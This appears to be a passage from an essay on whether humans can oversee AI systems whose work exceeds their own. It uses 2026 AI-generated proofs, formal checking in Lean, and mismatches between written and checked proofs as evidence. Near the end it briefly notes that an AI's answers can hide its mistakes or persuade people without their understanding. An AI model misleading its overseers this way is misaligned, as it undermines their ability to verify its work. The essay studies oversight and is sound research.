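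In this picture, the workers never become experts, but the manual can contain expertise. A team might spend years writing and testing it, which few organisers of crowd work would do for a single job. The team must still foresee what the workers will encounter, so a manual can fail for the same reason as a fixed workflow. If the workers asked for a revision, someone would have to understand enough of the project to know what to change. That person would need the context that the small tasks were meant to make unnecessary.

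### More than any member knows

Scientists collectively know more than any one of them can, and this hasn't kept individual scientists ignorant. One of the clearest cases is the classification of the finite simple groups, which are building blocks of symmetry in roughly the way that primes are building blocks of whole numbers. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how about a hundred mathematicians spread the proof over hundreds of articles. No referee ever read all of it, and together the mathematicians established a result that none of them could have checked alone.

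But each author had years of training and could spend years more on one part of the proof. The classification therefore supports the claim that groups can go beyond any individual, but not that they can do so by splitting the work into ten-minute pieces. It also fits Hall's explanation of why science succeeds, since the authors had different backgrounds.

The mathematicians were also wrong to announce in 1983 that the classification was complete. One case remained open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in more than 1,200 pages. A gap can go unnoticed for a long time when nobody has the whole argument in mind.

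A proof can also be too much for a group to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. It consisted of some 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, a panel of referees said it was 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't check all the computations. Hales started a project to write out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check, and finished it with his collaborators in 2014. By 2026, AI systems were producing proofs in this form.

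### Following an idea that a machine found

A mathematician can accept a theorem because a computer has checked its proof, without understanding the proof. Understanding it means knowing which ideas make it work, well enough to use them elsewhere or to say what would fail if an assumption changed. Someone can also understand a proof they could not have found.

These achievements are relevant to different versions of Christiano's claim. Accepting an AI's theorem shows only that people have a reliable way to check it. Understanding the theorem is relevant to ascription universality, which requires a team to know what a program knows but lets the team study the program for clues. To show that HCH could match the AI, people would have to be able to find the proof themselves.

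People quickly understood the first major result of 2026, which concerned the unit distance problem. The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid of points spaced one unit apart has 180 such pairs. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n: for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, it eventually stays below n raised to that exponent. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics.

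According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, experts whose comments were released with the announcement called the method "clever" and "elegant", so some people had followed it before the public heard of it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that a group of nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The improvement is better evidence that people understood the idea than a correct summary would be, because they got more out of it than the model had. They still have work to do on the problem, because disproving Erdős's limit doesn't establish the true one.

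### One remaining miracle

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length, using polynomials. Suppose that such a map never sends two nearby inputs to the same output. The conjecture said that it then never sends any two inputs to the same output, however far apart they are. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map on lists of three numbers that meets the condition but sends these inputs to the same place:

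- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Each gives (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can confirm with a few minutes of arithmetic. Anthropic's Claude Fable did work that led to the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle, and their entry has the same date as the announcement.

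It was much harder to see why such a map should exist. More than a thousand coefficients have to cancel, but three polynomials of the right degree have only 360 coefficients between them to adjust. Other mathematicians found a geometric explanation, and the next day Tao rewrote it using less specialised mathematics in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new.

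His version starts with ordinary multiplication. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and the cubic (z − 1)(z − 2)(z − 3) can arise in three ways, depending on which factor was the linear one:

- (z − 1) times (z − 2)(z − 3)
- (z − 2) times (z − 1)(z − 3)
- (z − 3) times (z − 1)(z − 2)

So three different inputs give the same output. But if the coefficients change only slightly, so do the factors, and one can still tell which factor was linear. Once a rule fixes how the two polynomials are scaled and keeps their roots apart, multiplication always gives different outputs for nearby inputs but the same output for some distant ones, as the counterexample requires.

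These polynomials have too many coefficients, so Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of the space they form. For a suitable choice, the slice has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional complex space. Tao can confirm this by algebra, but he calls it a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several of his calculations.

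People therefore understood most of the idea in about a day and knew which part they hadn't explained. The counterexample fit in a paragraph, which helped a great deal.

### Two weeks for a synthesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula estimates this count to within about 1.1 million. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version that allows a larger error. OpenAI released a proof of it on 6 October 2026, along with hundreds of other results.

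Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through the proof by 19 October. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one combined known ones in a surprising way. It relied partly on techniques from Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, who were among those working to understand it. Because people with years of experience in exactly the right area could recognise the pieces, two weeks is probably close to the least time experts would need to understand a long proof.

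This did not happen for most of OpenAI's other October results. Liu counts 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified when they appeared. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) said in *oai-math-revised* that the texts could be difficult to understand, and invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them. Liu also reports that in August OpenAI had released results on ten open problems, each with a certificate in the proof-checking language Lean. Such a certificate assures mathematicians that a theorem is true, but they still have to extract the ideas behind it.

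The text that people read may not contain the argument that the machine checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September result about the equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. A reader could have studied the text carefully without learning why the checked proof worked.

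### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof probably contained more Lean code than people had written in the language's history.

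Accepting the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
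3. The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent tools.
4. Every step is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

A person can carry out all of these checks without knowing why the theorem is true. Alpöge wrote that he hadn't yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that he also wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

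Alpöge's note did give the starting point, which was to adapt a method that already worked for a simpler related problem. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked this result last of three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. At first look, it seemed to him to use the full power of several modern areas of number theory. He expected that people would need some time to digest it, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge about it.

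Alpöge had said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Much of that was evidently unnecessary, because five days after the release a rewritten Lean proof appeared with a compact edition of 112,827 lines. At one minute per line, the original would take about 145 working years to read and the compact edition about one.

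This matters for Christiano's relativity textbook, where progress depends on whether people can keep shortening what newcomers must read. Mathematicians have shortened proofs before. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored him. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824. But a short proof can be dense, so a line of the compact edition may take much longer than a minute to understand.

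Fukui describes two early guides to the proof that were available by late November. One has 265 pages and reduces the central inequality to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. AI agents produced the other by going through the compact edition unit by unit, and no person had refereed it yet. Both may be useful, but having them doesn't mean that people understand the proof.

A few weeks is also far too short to conclude that people can't understand the proof. It would be evidence of a limit if specialists still couldn't understand it after many years, even with good AI tools and a much shorter version. If they succeed, that will be evidence that people can learn from a much more capable system, at least when they can examine its finished work.

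### Using a proof without reading it

Mathematicians disagree about how much is missing when nobody understands a proof. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, also regards understanding as the goal, but doesn't think Alpöge should have kept the proof to himself until he understood it. Persiflage argues that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but now one can exist without that understanding, and concludes that work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin.

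Part of this dispute is about the word "proof". What people can do with a result they don't understand matters more for supervision, and they can do quite a lot. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) builds on one of OpenAI's manuscripts in number theory. Its author posed the new problem and decided which checks to make. Claude made the original argument explicit, wrote the Lean files and drafted most of the text. The author chose to rely on the formal proof instead of OpenAI's written argument, but did work through the proofs in the new paper.

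Improving on an AI's result is no longer clear evidence that a person understands the result. The people who improved the unit distance result came up with the new ideas themselves, but here Claude did much of the technical work. To measure the author's understanding, one would have to find out what the author could now do without Claude.

In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposes using AI to help people understand a subject instead of replacing them. Several new arguments rule out a kind of exception called a Siegel zero. Each should also limit the size of a possible tenth number in a list of nine that runs from 1 to 163. Mathematicians have known since 1952 that no tenth number exists, but they can compare the arguments by how low a limit each one gives. AI is well suited to the tedious work of calculating these limits. People would then have to explain why one argument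 gives a lower limit than another.

Mathematicians may have less reason to attempt a problem once AI has solved it. Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil a famous problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians often develop new ideas while failing to solve a problem, as Garrabrant did on his way to logical induction. If AI solves a problem first, fewer people may make those failed attempts, and mathematicians may become less able to find the next result.

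### Whether people could have found the results

Every step in Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample is fairly ordinary, but that doesn't mean a patient team could have found it. Tao begins with multiplication of polynomials because he already knew that this would lead somewhere. A team in 2025 would have had thousands of other starting points and no way to tell which was right.

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is more encouraging for Christiano's view. Since it combined existing ideas, a large enough group of specialists could in principle have tried the combination. But people who had invented some of the techniques hadn't seen how to connect them, which is a reason for caution. Like Ramanujan's results, the proof is much easier to follow than to discover.

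The AI systems often failed to discover anything either. Liu reports that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of results, came from about 4,000 attempted problems. Some systems also had human guidance. Torres cites a Quanta report that contrasts most of OpenAI's October results, which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of guiding Claude. His success is some evidence that an expert with an AI assistant can reach results that people had failed to find for over 160 years. It is weaker evidence that his own understanding grew to match, because Claude went beyond what he could follow.

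Now that these proofs are public, nobody can cleanly test whether people would have found them. A laboratory could run such a test with a new theorem that people had tried and failed to prove, before releasing its machine-checked proof. It could give several teams of mathematicians only the statement, give other teams the main idea, a list of intermediate steps or the whole proof, and allow them all months to work. If teams often succeeded with the main idea but never without it, people would lack the insight but be able to carry it out. If they needed the list of steps, their difficulty would be in dividing up the work.

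### Without a proof checker

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of supervision because its definitions are exact and a valid step stays valid no matter who uses it. A checker can therefore prevent errors from building up over a very long argument.

Formal checking can also reveal a gap that a human critic only suspects. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper claiming to solve a problem about magic squares. A reviewer thought it probably contained a subtle error but didn't look for one, and suggested writing the proof in Lean. Fukui did this with AI coding agents. To complete the last step, he had to state a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he realized he had never proved it. The reviewer had been in much the same position as a debater facing an obfuscated argument, suspecting a flaw but unable to say where it was.

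When mathematicians have only a written argument, they can disagree for years about whether it is correct. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous statement about adding whole numbers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in 2018, and Mochizuki rejected their objection. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but the wider community hasn't accepted the proof. The dispute has continued even though these experts share precise definitions and have had plenty of time.

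AI reviewers don't fully solve this problem. Liu describes a case in which three AI systems reviewed a written proof for 12 rounds without finding an error. A specialised checking system, which uses one agent to propose errors and another to confirm them, then found one. Without a formal proof, nobody could be sure that no other errors remained.

Economic policy and AI safety have no agreed formal statement of what it means for a policy to benefit society or for an AI to be honest. Experts could examine Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but in these fields choosing the statement would be a large part of the problem. Even in the mathematics of fluid flow, people disputed whether OpenAI's formal statement captured the informal one. The steps of a policy argument also depend on evidence, which can be biased, out of date or missing.

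People can know that a mathematical result is true before they understand it, so they can study it without worrying that it will mislead them. In other subjects, they have to judge a claim while learning from it. In the trials of people judging with AI help, the model's answers could make people miss its mistakes. So a person might think they understand an AI's theory of inflation when it has only persuaded them.

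Success in such subjects would be stronger evidence for Christiano's claim than anything in mathematics so far. Laboratory science would be a reasonable place to start, because experiments can test an AI's predictions even though no program can check its explanation. Researchers could give people several months to study an AI's theory of how a disease spreads through the body. They would then predict the results of new experiments, without the AI's help, before anyone ran them. The experiments should include some where the AI's theory is wrong. People who understood the theory might notice the mistakes, while those who had only learned to trust the AI would repeat them.
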